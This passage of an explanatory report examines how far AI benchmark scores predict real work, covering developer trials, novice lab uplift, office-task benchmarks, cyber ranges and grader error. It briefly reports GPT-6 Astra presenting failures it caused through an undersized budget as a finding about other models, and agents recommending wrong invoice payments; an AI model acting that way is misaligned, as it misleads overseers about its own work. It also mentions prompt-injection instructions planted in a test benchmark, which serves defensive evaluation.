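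Leaving a small share of such tasks out of a study can hide most of the benefit. Suppose that AI shortens a tenth of a developer's work, measured in hours without AI, by 90% and the rest by 4%. The true saving is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 4%, or 12.6%, but if the developer keeps the first group of tasks out of the study, the researchers measure 4%. The tasks that developers did submit show some sign of this pattern. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous blogger, estimated an average speed-up of 6%, and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

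METR believes that by early 2026 AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, and that its new figures are probably a lower bound. This is plausible, but the evidence is largely conversations with developers, and the first trial showed that developers can badly misjudge AI's effect on their speed. METR also expects the problem to get worse as models improve, so the trials that could best check a benchmark against working time are getting harder to run while scores reach new highs.

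### Novices in a laboratory

In biology, benchmark scores had suggested that language models could give real help to people with no training. By 2025 the best models outperformed experts on written tests of laboratory protocols and troubleshooting, and governments worried that novices could use them to acquire dangerous skills. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with hands-on laboratory work. They gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, up to 39 four-hour sessions to work through tasks that together model the process of making a virus. Half had the internet without language models, and the other half also had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, chosen for their scores on biology benchmarks.

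Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, but its 95% interval is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62, because only nine people succeeded. The trial found no benefit from the models, and it could not rule out that they doubled the completion rate.

The finer measures were more favourable to the models. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing the data, the researchers devised an analysis that pools all the tasks. It estimates that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

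For a model's knowledge to help a novice in the lab, the novice has to get the right answer out of the model and then carry it out by hand. Participants got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but on the cloning task the models often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to request the correct ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show how to do the physical steps. Unlike the developers in METR's study, the participants who used models lost confidence in them over the weeks.

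The result shows that models could beat experts on a written test while helping beginners only modestly, if at all. The models date from mid-2025, so this may not hold for current ones.

### What counts as a result

Researchers who measure output instead of time usually find larger gains. Becker and colleagues cite earlier field studies in which AI raised the number of lines, code changes or pull requests by 14% to 51%. Their own trial would also have shown a large gain if they had counted lines of code. On issues where developers could use AI, they wrote 47% more code per forecast hour of work, even though they took 19% longer.

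Pull requests are a better measure than lines of code because each is at least meant to be a finished change. But developers can split the same work into more pull requests, and they have a reason to when their employer sets a target, such as the "2x mandate" examined in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026). The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) also urges caution about an internal study at Anthropic, where engineers reported large gains and merged more pull requests per day, because such figures describe the volume of output rather than productivity.

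After code is written, somebody has to review it, combine it with other people's code and decide that it is ready to release, and then users have to want the product. If AI speeds up only the writing, work piles up at the next stage. *Vibe Coding* cites data from the software company Faros AI on 22,000 developers that fit this account. Individual gains persisted, but review time and the number of bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster.

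Reviewers who fall behind may also start approving work with less care, which would make a merge weaker evidence that the code is good. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of merged pull requests that people wrote with AI in open-source projects had received no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined merged pull requests at 224 organisations with AI projects and found that human comments per thousand lines had fallen since early 2024, even on code with no trace of AI. METR's maintainers read the patches they judged, but a company that counts merges today may be counting changes that nobody but the author has read.

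Whether a benchmark predicted real results depends on which outcome is measured. Someone who took the SWE-bench scores of early 2025 as a sign that developers would produce more pull requests would have been right, but they would have been wrong to expect experienced developers to finish their own issues faster. No single outcome is the correct one to use, though a firm that sells software should care more about releases and sales than about pull requests. Choosing the outcome after seeing the results is risky, because with this many measures available, almost any score can appear to have predicted something.

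### Most of the way to a finished job

Epoch AI's trial of models on its own staff's work comes closest to testing whether an employer could hand a job over to a model. The trial covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The leading models met 65% of the criteria by which Epoch judges its employees, but Hong and colleagues add that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every output if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a budget, which caused 22% of runs to return no answer, and then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

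A model can score 65% and produce no usable work, because a job usually has to meet all its requirements. If a job had ten independent requirements and a model had a 65% chance of meeting each, it would meet all ten about 1% of the time. At 95% each, it would do so about 60% of the time. Real requirements are not independent, and Hong and colleagues suspect that models meet the easier ones first. Even so, usefulness may lag far behind a score for a long time and then catch up quickly.

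That has already happened with one task. Epoch removed basic chart-making from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The published average therefore leaves out a task the models have largely mastered, which makes them look somewhat further from doing Epoch's work than they are.

In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on Epoch's general capability index, which combines many benchmarks. Yet Hong found that this model and others fell below Epoch's standard for employees. A few tasks at one research organisation are not enough to establish how well the index predicts performance in office work generally.

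### Rankings hold up better than levels

All of these comparisons concern how much a model will get done. Benchmarks have a better record at predicting which model will do better. The best-known evidence comes from image recognition, where researchers competed for most of the 2010s on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used the same test images for so long that many suspected they had tuned their models to them. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar collected new test images, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and ran existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models kept nearly the same order, and each point of improvement on the old images corresponded to slightly more than a point on the new ones. If researchers had merely been tuning their models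 to the old images, the later models should have gained less on the new ones. Recht and his colleagues concluded that accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder.

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt generalises from such results in the 2026 book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, arguing that benchmarks rank models reliably but that their accuracy figures rarely hold on different data. Hardt and Salaudeen had earlier tested this with ImageNot, a dataset as large as ImageNet but deliberately very different. When they trained well-known model designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. This may explain how the field could make progress with imprecise tests.

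A little algebra shows when a ranking should carry over. Suppose that the real result $y_j$ of model $j$ depends on its score $s_j$ like this:

$$y_j = a + b\,s_j + u_j$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ are the same for every model, and $u_j$ stands for whatever is peculiar to model $j$. Harder photographs or stricter reviewers change $a$ and $b$, which can make every level wrong but leaves the order alone as long as $b$ is positive. Model $j$ really is better than model $k$ whenever

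$$b\,(s_j - s_k) > u_k - u_j$$

A large lead on the benchmark therefore usually survives, while a small one survives only if the two models are alike in other respects.

Models ranked on ImageNet were all trained on the same images. Developers of language models choose their own training data and rarely disclose it, so one model may have been trained much more than another on the kind of task a benchmark tests. Hardt therefore trusts raw rankings of language models less than ImageNet rankings, and proposes giving every model the same training on that kind of task before testing it. This compares more fairly what models could learn to do, but most buyers want to know how a model will perform as sold.

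METR's maintainer study is consistent with the algebra, although five models are too few to estimate a correlation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests on 30 tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 51, and the number of patches that maintainers would merge also rose a lot. Claude Opus 4 passed 60, but its merge rate was barely higher than 3.7 Sonnet's because most of the additional passes had poor code quality. GPT-5 passed 61, even though its code quality was weaker than Opus 4's. A buyer could safely have used the scores to rule out the oldest model, but not to choose between Opus 4 and GPT-5. Even with a correct ranking, the buyer would not have known whether the best model was worth paying for.

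### Is the gap in the benchmark or in the reader?

On Epoch AI's podcast, Burnham and Adamczewski drew different lessons from this record. If told in 2020 that AI would one day answer questions like those in GPQA, Adamczewski, who builds benchmarks at Epoch, would have predicted far larger effects on the economy than people saw when models reached about 50%. Adamczewski blamed this partly on personal naivety, but also saw a wider pattern in which researchers keep designing tests to capture something broad, and models keep doing well on them before they are as useful as the scores suggest. Long, complicated work may be very hard to fit into a test.

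Burnham thought that people had expected too much from benchmarks. GPQA showed that a model could answer self-contained science questions, and GDPval showed that models could take on self-contained office tasks, which in Burnham's experience they now do much better than a year earlier. Burnham said it would have been foolish to expect GDPval to forecast the automation of whole jobs. On this view, benchmarks should use tasks that people care about for their own sake, so that nobody has to extrapolate far. Burnham also pointed out that enormous investment and growing revenue have followed the rise in scores, so the scores were a correct sign that something important was happening.

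Adamczewski and Burnham disagreed even about the old case of Winograd schemas, sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader can resolve only with some knowledge of the world. Researchers once treated these as a milestone on the way to general intelligence. Models mastered them, but no sweeping change followed right away. Adamczewski doubted that AI would have had much impact if progress had stopped there. Burnham replied that a computer people can talk to is already a major technology, and that businesses would have needed years to exploit it.

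The maintainer study counts against the strongest version of Burnham's position. SWE-bench uses bugs from real projects, the kind of task Burnham recommends, but its scores still overstated how many patches the projects would accept. Choosing tasks that matter is not enough if the grader checks only part of what makes a solution acceptable. Burnham could fairly answer that the benchmark only ever claimed to measure passing tests, but few people who quote a SWE-bench score mean only that. Forecasters have to consider how people use scores as well as what the scores strictly support, so Adamczewski's habit of discounting them is safer for now.

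Neither thinks the gap makes benchmarks useless, and Burnham sketched a way to find out how far scores generalise. Researchers would keep two very different benchmarks secret, say one of routine office work and one of new video games, and see whether models improved on both at the same time. Adamczewski doubted that success at a new game would reveal much about how an AI would do as an office temp. Another difficulty, Burnham conceded, is that an AI company might happen to have bought training material that closely resembled one of the secret tests.

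## What makes a test task realistic?

People can misjudge real-world performance by extrapolating too far from a benchmark. Builders can reduce how much extrapolation is needed by making the tasks more like real work. Most new benchmarks of office work are described as realistic, but realism covers several features that vary separately. For example, a builder can take a task from a real job and still remove everything that made the job difficult.

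### What to look for in a task

A reader can judge how realistic a task is by checking where it came from, how much context the model gets, how clear the goal is, whether the model can ask questions and revise its work, whether other people act while the model works, and what consequences a mistake has.

How clearly a task states its goal affects what it tests. *DAYJOB* (2026), from Surge AI, which sells training data, includes 50 simulated tax cases with 1,789 files in total. In one case, a client called Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether she should sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly concluded that either date would preserve a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains, but it didn't mention that she would lose the tax break if the sale slipped past the end of August 2027. Anna hadn't asked about this, but a good accountant would have brought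 it up. If her request had ended with "and list any deadlines", the task would no longer have tested whether the agent notices the problem unprompted, even with the same files and tax law.

The context supplied with a task can also reveal part of the answer. An employee who updates a budget may first have to find the current spreadsheet among five old ones. If the benchmark builder supplies only the current one, the model doesn't have to do that search.

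Other unrealistic features make a test harder than the job. An employee who is unsure what a client wants can ask, and a manager can send back a weak draft with comments. Many benchmarks allow neither questions nor feedback, so they can understate what a model would achieve at work.

Tasks built from fixed files also leave out customers who change their minds and, in computer security, opponents who try to stop the work. Most scoring rules count an ugly chart and a payment to the wrong supplier as one failure each, but a firm might reasonably prefer the model that fails more often if its failures do less harm.

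### Tasks written by professionals

For GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of office work, Patwardhan and colleagues asked professionals to write tasks based on their own jobs. The researchers began with the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product. From these sectors they chose 44 occupations, taking those with the largest total wages in each sector among jobs done mostly on a computer. The task writers had 14 years of experience on average. They produced 1,320 tasks, and OpenAI published 220 of them.

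Each task comes with instructions and any files the model needs, and the model has one attempt to produce a finished product such as a report or a slide deck. Patwardhan and colleagues left out work that depends on proprietary software or communication with other people. At launch in 2025, expert graders rated the output of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than a professional's in just under 48% of comparisons.

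Mercor, a company that sells data and evaluations to AI developers, has since rerun the public tasks and written an extension that it keeps secret. Claude Opus 5 scored 85.6% on the public tasks and 62.9% on the extension, and Grok 4.6 scored 86.0% and 61.8%. According to Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology*, the rerun covers 213 of the 220 tasks, and a language model grades each output. The 85.6% is therefore an average grade, not a measure of how often experts would prefer the model's work.

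Of the five leading models that Mercor lists, Claude Fable 5 had the lowest score on the public tasks (78.6%) and the highest on the secret ones (65.3%). The extension may be harder, but difficulty alone doesn't easily explain why the order changed. Developers may have trained some models on the public tasks or on close imitations of them.

### Projects that somebody paid for

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025), a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses work that freelancers had already sold. It contains 240 projects in 23 categories from the freelance platform Upwork, including architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. Each project includes the client's brief, the client's files and the work the freelancer delivered. On average, the projects cost about $630 and took people 29 hours, more than four times as long as a GDPval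 task.

This design has the unusual advantage of using work that a client paid for, so we know the work was worth doing. The client also accepted the freelancer's version, which gives graders a sensible standard. They judge whether someone who wanted that version would probably be satisfied with the model's.

At launch, the best agent, Manus, met this standard on 2.5% of the projects. Burnham later said on Epoch AI's podcast that GDPval was close to saturated and that the Remote Labor Index definitely was not. Failures on the index were easy to see. For example, one model that was asked to draw the Superman logo submitted an unrecognisable blob.

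In the same month of 2025, two benchmarks based on real professional work gave top scores of about 48% and 2.5%, so knowing only that both tests were "realistic" would not have been enough to predict either score. The Remote Labor Index has longer projects and far more visual and multimedia work than the other benchmark, and its graders asked a different question.

### Requests that people had already made

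*ShellBench* (Ewington-Pitsos, 2026) describes 100 everyday tasks based on more than 10 million requests that people made to AI agents. *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) explains that the benchmark's builders modelled the tasks on patterns in anonymised interactions. Koc is the chief architect of the OpenClaw Foundation, which led the project and makes one of the five harnesses tested.

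The tasks include reconciling expenses, answering long email threads and booking venues. Koc said in an interview that the focus was on everyday use (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*). The requests are short, and the model has to find the relevant information among emails, calendar exports, receipts and spreadsheets. Some records are out of date, and some workspaces contain malicious instructions that the builders planted.

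The builders ran 12 models in the five harnesses at three levels of reasoning effort, for 53,100 attempts in all. GPT-6 Astra came first with 62.5%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 61.9% and GPT-6.1 Sol with 61.4%. GPT-6.1 Sol cost about a sixth as much per attempt as GPT-6 Astra, so a buyer would care much more about the price than about the 1.1-point difference in score.

An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion, and many of the criteria concern safety. Faisal (2026), in *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks*, reports that agents met all the correctness criteria in 26,151 attempts, but that 2,589 of these failed a safety check. This lets us work out how much the safety checks lower the score:

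$$\frac{26{,}151}{53{,}100} \approx 49.2\% \qquad\qquad \frac{26{,}151 - 2{,}589}{53{,}100} \approx 44.4\%$$

A benchmark that checked only correctness would have given an average score almost 5 points higher, because it would have counted attempts as successful even when the agent finished the job but also did something its user would not have wanted. In one task, agents recommended duplicate or incorrect invoice payments 40.3% of the time.

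Omissions caused 51% of the failures. In a task about planning a dinner party, agents picked the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts, but only 152 of those met every requirement. The rest most often lacked the files that supported the agent's budget and timing. How serious this is depends on the host, who may want only a restaurant, so strict criteria can lower a score without making the test more realistic.

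### What each source leaves out

Professionals who write tasks from their own work will tend to choose parts they can explain on a page. A freelance platform lists jobs a client has already separated from the rest of the business, described and priced. Mazeika and colleagues also had to exclude freelance work that involves ongoing contact with a client, such as tutoring, or with a team, such as project management.

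Logs record real demand, but only for tasks people think an agent might do. If nobody trusts an agent to negotiate with a landlord, the logs will contain no such requests, even if people often negotiate with landlords. As agents improve, people will ask for different things, and a benchmark based on last year's logs will become less representative.

The source of the tasks also doesn't determine how difficult they are. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, collected 1,490 assignments from more than 250 professionals in 55 industries, much as OpenAI had done for GDPval. The assignments would take a person hours to weeks, and a partly correct result gets no credit. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) reports that the best system, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, completed 26.2% of them. Stronger models have come out since that result in July, but the low score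 mostly reflects the length of the assignments and the strict grading. Models do worse on this test than on GDPval, but that doesn't show that it is more realistic.

Builders have to vary one feature while keeping the task the same to find out how much that feature matters, as Patwardhan and colleagues did when they shortened GPT-5's instructions. Similar experiments could let the model ask a question or revise a draft. We would learn more from these than from another benchmark that differs from existing ones in many ways at once.

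### A test that lists its departures from reality

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models could carry out cyberattacks. It used to adapt public hacking puzzles, in which players look for a hidden piece of text. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes these puzzles as too simple and unrealistic, partly because they poorly represent defenders' monitoring. The institute therefore began building cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model can attack.

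AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from its hardest cyber range, the network of a fictional research company. AISI did not deliberately build a route into the network. A model starts on a separate machine with no credentials and has to recover a scrambled form of an administrator's password. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, notes that AISI spent much of its technical report on how the test differed from a real attack. The table lists the main differences and which way each probably pushed the result.

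| Departure from a real attack | Probable effect on the models' success |
|---|---|
| No security team, and no human or AI response to incidents | Easier |
| A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines | Easier |
| AISI switched off the models' safeguards | Easier than with the public versions |
| A Windows feature that protects credentials was off, and the software patches were not current | Easier |
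| No real users to deceive and no neglected old systems | Harder |
| No human expert to guide the model, and limits on budget and harness | Harder |
| A small network on the company's own premises, with no cloud services | Unclear |

Readers can use this list to work out which conclusions still hold. Real companies also misconfigure their routers, so in one sense that fault made the test more realistic. But it let the models skip the first stage of the attack, so we can't tell from the result whether they would have got through that stage. The result does show that they can find a route through well-protected internal systems even when nobody has planted one.

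The lack of a security team in the test matters more. The median run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, which would give an alert team a long time to notice. A company with such a team therefore cannot tell from this test whether it would have stopped the attack, though the result is much more worrying for a company with nobody on watch at the weekend.

### Which jobs the benchmarks cover

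Even if every task were realistic, a set of benchmarks could still miss most kinds of work. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, published in October 2026, estimates how much work benchmarks miss. Mercor used O*NET, a US government database that divides the workforce into 923 occupations and lists 18,797 tasks they involve.

Mercor selected 29 benchmarks in which a model has to do work rather than answer questions, and which leading models had not saturated. All had at least 25 public tasks, except some of Mercor's own, for which it could use private tasks. A language model matched each benchmark prompt to the O*NET tasks it resembled. Human experts checked this matching only on Mercor's own benchmarks. An O*NET task counted as covered if at least five prompts matched it.

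By this standard, the benchmarks cover 924 tasks, or about 5%, across 208 occupations. Mercor then used estimates, also from a language model, of how long workers spend on each task, and concluded that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

Coverage is very uneven. It reaches 29 of the 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, but only 12 of the 89 among healthcare practitioners and 9 of the 62 in education. Tasks in occupations with a large total wage bill are more likely to be covered. Lawyers' tasks that AI could plausibly help with are heavily covered, while those of legal secretaries and court clerks are hardly covered, although AI could help with them about as much. Mercor suggests that builders are targeting the largest labour markets first.

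The 90% figure is easy to misread. It includes a lot of physical work, which tests of office software can't cover. Mercor also warns that any incomplete list of benchmarks will make coverage look lower than it is. Mercor excluded saturated benchmarks, so it may have counted some tasks as uncovered because models already do them well. It also limited the number of benchmarks per job family, which mainly lowers the apparent coverage of software engineering.

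Errors in O*NET may have the opposite effect. *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that Stanford researchers interviewed 132 workers in six occupations and found 79 tasks with no counterpart in O*NET. That is about 13 per occupation, compared with an average of 20 listed in O*NET. The interviewers may have divided the work into smaller tasks than O*NET does, but tasks missing from O*NET are probably missing from benchmarks too.

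Mercor has a commercial interest in the gaps it found, because it could make money by filling them. In Foody (2026), *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, its chief executive writes that the company gives enterprises the data and evaluation they need to adapt AI models. However, *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work* summarises an earlier mapping, which also found that agent benchmarks concentrate on software engineering far more than employment does.

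### Why some work is easier to test

Wage bills explain only part of this pattern. To turn a piece of work into a benchmark task, a builder must be able to copy the materials, put every model in the same starting position, and recognise a good result. Software meets all three conditions unusually well. Open-source projects are public, a program can restore an old version in seconds, and many bug fixes come with tests.

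Other work fails at least one condition. A hospital can't publish its patients' records. A sales manager's decision to keep a difficult client depends on years of phone calls that nobody recorded, and the firm may not know for two years whether the decision was right.

Builders make the same selection within an occupation. O*NET's list for lawyers includes drafting contracts, presenting evidence in court and supervising legal assistants. A builder can put a contract in a folder and write down what a good revision should contain, but testing supervision would require assistants who make mistakes, take offence and improve. A task that counts as covered may also be tested only in part. On Mercor's map, five prompts about a written memo are enough to cover "advise clients concerning business transactions", even if none of them includes a client's reply.

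### Do self-contained tasks predict what people can delegate?

Burnham replies that a test need not resemble a whole job to be useful. On Epoch AI's podcast, Burnham repeated an analogy from a colleague, Florian Brand, who compared GDPval's tasks to fixing bugs or adding small features. AI does such things well and hasn't replaced software engineers, but they now spend much more of their time delegating and managing than writing code. On this view, AI that scores well on self-contained office tasks should change office work in a similar way.

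The best direct evidence for this comes from accounting. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes how Mercor hired 12 junior accountants to do simplified versions of tasks from one of its benchmarks. They scored about 37% on average, and most attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts, each in less than ten minutes. A firm with tasks like these, already written out with the files attached, should clearly give them to the model.

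The accountants' 37% score also shows how much the test differs from their job. All of them were licensed, and they would not keep their jobs if they got nearly two-thirds of their work wrong. At work they can ask what a client meant, look at last year's return and have a senior colleague correct a draft. The test doesn't allow this help, so it probably understates their ability and exaggerates the model's advantage over an accountant in an office.

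Barton observes that AI has added little, if anything, to US productivity growth despite sharply rising benchmark scores. Adamczewski made a similar complaint about GDPval, which OpenAI had presented as an early indicator of automation. Mercor's map suggests a partial explanation. If the benchmarked tasks take up 10% of working hours, using AI to halve the time spent on each of them in every firm would cut total working time by only 5%. Few firms have come close to halving the time these tasks take, so weak productivity figures are not strong evidence that the scores are inaccurate for the tasks they cover.

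Delegation also takes preparation, which GDPval's estimate of time saved leaves out. Let $C$ be the extra time that an expert needs to collect the files and write down what they would otherwise keep in their head. With $M$ for the model's time, $R$ for review, $w$ for the model's win rate and $H$ for the time the expert would need alone, delegation saves time only if

$$C < wH - M - R$$

For GPT-5 the right-hand side was 0.39 × 404 − 4.5 − 109, or about 44 minutes. An expert who needed an hour to prepare a seven-hour task would have saved time by doing the task themselves. If $w$ rose to 80% and the other figures stayed the same, the limit would be about three and a half hours, and preparation would rarely be an obstacle. Burnham's reply therefore becomes stronger as models improve, even if nobody makes the tests more realistic.

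ShellBench leaves some of this preparation to the model, which has to find the right files itself. It ran each task three times under identical conditions, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded all three times on 48.8% of tasks and at least once on 75.1%, according to Faisal. If every attempt had an independent 62.5% chance of success, those figures would be about 24% and 95%. The model was therefore reliable on roughly half of the tasks and failed every time on a quarter. This consistency helps users learn which requests are safe to delegate, but they have to learn it task by task, because they can't identify the reliable tasks from an average success rate.

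## How can success on realistic work be checked?

A program can grade a task only if somebody can specify in advance what counts as success. This is easy for many bugs but hard for most office work. Hong and colleagues found that, on Epoch's own work, models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones. They gave Claude Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's graphic style, but it still produced a chart too cluttered to read easily. A program could have checked every number in that chart without detecting the clutter.

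Other graders can handle vaguer work, but they cost more or make more mistakes.

### What a grader's mistakes do to a score

Let $p$ be the true success rate, $g$ the share of good work that the grader rejects, and $f$ the share of bad work that it accepts. Then

$$\text{observed pass rate} = p(1-g) + (1-p)f$$

Suppose a model does good work 40% of the time, and the grader rejects 5% of good work and accepts 40% of bad work. The observed pass rate is 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.40, or 62%, and about 39% of those passes are bad work.

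The same grader would give 45.5% to a model with a true success rate of 10%, and 40% to a model that never succeeded. Lenient grading therefore inflates the scores of weak models most. It also understates progress, because each point of real improvement adds $1 - g - f$ points (here 0.55) to the score.

Anyone who knows $f$ and $g$ can recover the true rate:

$$p = \frac{\text{observed pass rate} - f}{1 - g - f}$$

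To estimate a grader's error rates, someone competent has to regrade a sample of its passes and failures. METR's maintainers did this for SWE-bench. Using those rates to correct a new model's score is valid only if the grader is as likely to pass bad work from that model as from the models in the sample.

### Hidden tests and final states

Tests that the model can't see are the cheapest of these graders to run, and benchmark builders don't have to write them if they take them from existing projects, as SWE-bench did. But tests check only the behaviour that the people who wrote them thought of, and they don't show whether anyone else could maintain the code.

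When an agent operates software, a program can check the state of the system after the attempt. Suppose a customer wants a refund for one of two orders. The program checks that the payments database shows one refund, for the right order and amount. It doesn't check how the agent got there, so it accepts any valid route. It also misses anything the database doesn't record, such as a false promise to the customer, and any damage in places it doesn't check. The builder could compare the whole database with an expected version, but then a harmless extra note would count as a failure. Most of the work is in building the simulated company and defining the right final state for every task, and grading takes almost no effort after that.

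Either kind of check can give partial credit, which changes what the score means. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists results on 122 professional tasks with verifiable outcomes. The leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, fully passed 45.9% of them but averaged a score of 77.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 passed one more task than GPT-6 Astra, but its average score was 1.5 points lower.

### Language models as judges

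When the output is a report or a design, benchmark builders often have an expert write a rubric, a list of criteria for that task, and a language model grades the output against it. An expert writes each rubric once and a second expert checks it. After that, grading each new model's output takes only computing time. This method misses faults that the rubric doesn't cover and faults that the grading model can't detect.

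The second problem can be severe. The Remote Labor Index uses human graders, and its builders tried to replace them with an agent. The agent opened the model's work and the freelancer's in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the model's version. They tuned it on four earlier models until its acceptance rate matched the human rate of 3.3%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that, on two newer models, the agent accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 6.25% and 8.33%.

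According to the formula, the agent must have accepted at least (0.179 − 0.0625)/0.9375, or 12%, of GPT-5.5's bad work, even if it never rejected good work. On the earlier models it accepted only about 3% of all projects, so it can't have accepted much more than 3% of the bad ones. Its $f$ therefore rose about fourfold or more from the old models to the new one, and no correction based on the old models would have worked.

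One of GPT-5.5's projects suggests why. A client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. To notice this, a grader has to open the 3D file and inspect the geometry. The Center for AI Safety points out that judges are as bad at operating such software as the models they grade. The judge still put both new models well above the older ones, so it was useful for tracking relative progress.

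Automatic graders seem to do better on ordinary office documents. OpenAI's automatic grader for GDPval agreed with experts only about 5 percentage points less often than experts agreed with each other. But even a small shortfall can bias a score if most of the errors are in the same direction.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, studied how far judges agree, using 350,000 judgments. Some of the variation in scores comes from real differences between systems ($\sigma_s^2$), and some comes from individual judges' tastes for particular systems ($\sigma_{sj}^2$). Reliability here is the share of variation in the final scores that reflects the systems themselves. With a single judge it can never exceed

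$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{sj}^2}$$

however many questions the benchmark has, because the judge brings the same tastes to every question. For MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, this limit was 0.798 with current judges, just below the usual standard of 0.8. Builders can raise it by adding judges, at a cost, or by changing the format. When judges compared two answers instead of scoring each one separately, the limit rose to 0.986. But the answer shown first won 8.6 percentage points more often than the same answer shown second, so a builder has to show every pair in both orders.

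Anand also found that LLM judges were more self-consistent than human experts. Consistency doesn't make them more accurate, because a judge that never opens the 3D file will accept the fake bathroom every time.

An LLM judge may also favour models related to it, perhaps because similar training gave them similar habits. In a test with five openly available judges, Anand found that judges from different model families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family. Favouritism would produce this pattern, but so would harmless differences in grading, and the study did not test which models benefited. A builder could check for favouritism by having experts grade the same outputs and seeing whether the judge accepts more bad work from related models than from others. Favouritism would change the ranking of the models, which LLM judges otherwise get mostly right. Until somebody has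 checked, it is safer to choose a judge unrelated to any of the models in the comparison.

### Experts and clients

For GDPval, experts compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. They could consider structure and style, which are hard to put into a rubric. But the comparison shows only which piece is better, and both may be unusable. Experts must also make new comparisons for every model.

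First Proof (2026), a recent test of research mathematics, shows how much labour expert grading can take. It gave five AI systems ten problems and brought in 30 expert reviewers for two days to grade the anonymised solutions. That is up to 60 working days for at most 50 solutions, whereas running GPT-6 Astra on all ten problems cost $36. The reviewers also found faults that a check for correctness would have missed. GPT-6 Astra answered seven problems correctly, but only four of its ten solutions cited earlier work adequately. The best system answered nine correctly, but reviewers still marked down a third of its responses for poor exposition.

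The Remote Labor Index tests whether a client would accept the work. This test is closest to what a business wants to know, because a client weighs all the requirements together. Semafor's *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* reports that a panel of 40 judges stood in for the clients when the benchmark came out. The best acceptance rate was 2.5% then and has since risen to 15.8%, achieved by Claude Fable 5. Part of this rise may come from a better harness, in which a second agent criticises each draft before submission.

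The judges never paid for the work and don't have to use it. The value of acceptance as evidence also depends on how thoroughly the work was inspected. A client who looked only at the bathroom picture might have accepted the work and discovered a month later that the 3D model was useless.

### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

Epoch AI and METR designed MirrorCode so that software projects that would take a person weeks can still be graded automatically. The model gets a program's documentation and a copy of the program that it can run but not read, and it has to write a new program that behaves identically. If the documentation is unclear, the model can run the original to see what it does.

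The correct output for any input is whatever the original program prints, so the builders can create hundreds or thousands of tests per program without working out each answer by hand. Epoch AI explains that they hide 34% of the tests on average because a model that could see them all could store the answers in a table. The tests run on a separate system that doesn't contain the original, so the new program can't call it. A task counts as solved only if every test passes.

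Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch guesses that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best AI-written versions passed all but one of the 2,001 tests, failing on a rarely used command for editing dates. They did not solve the task under the strict rule, which requires passing every test.

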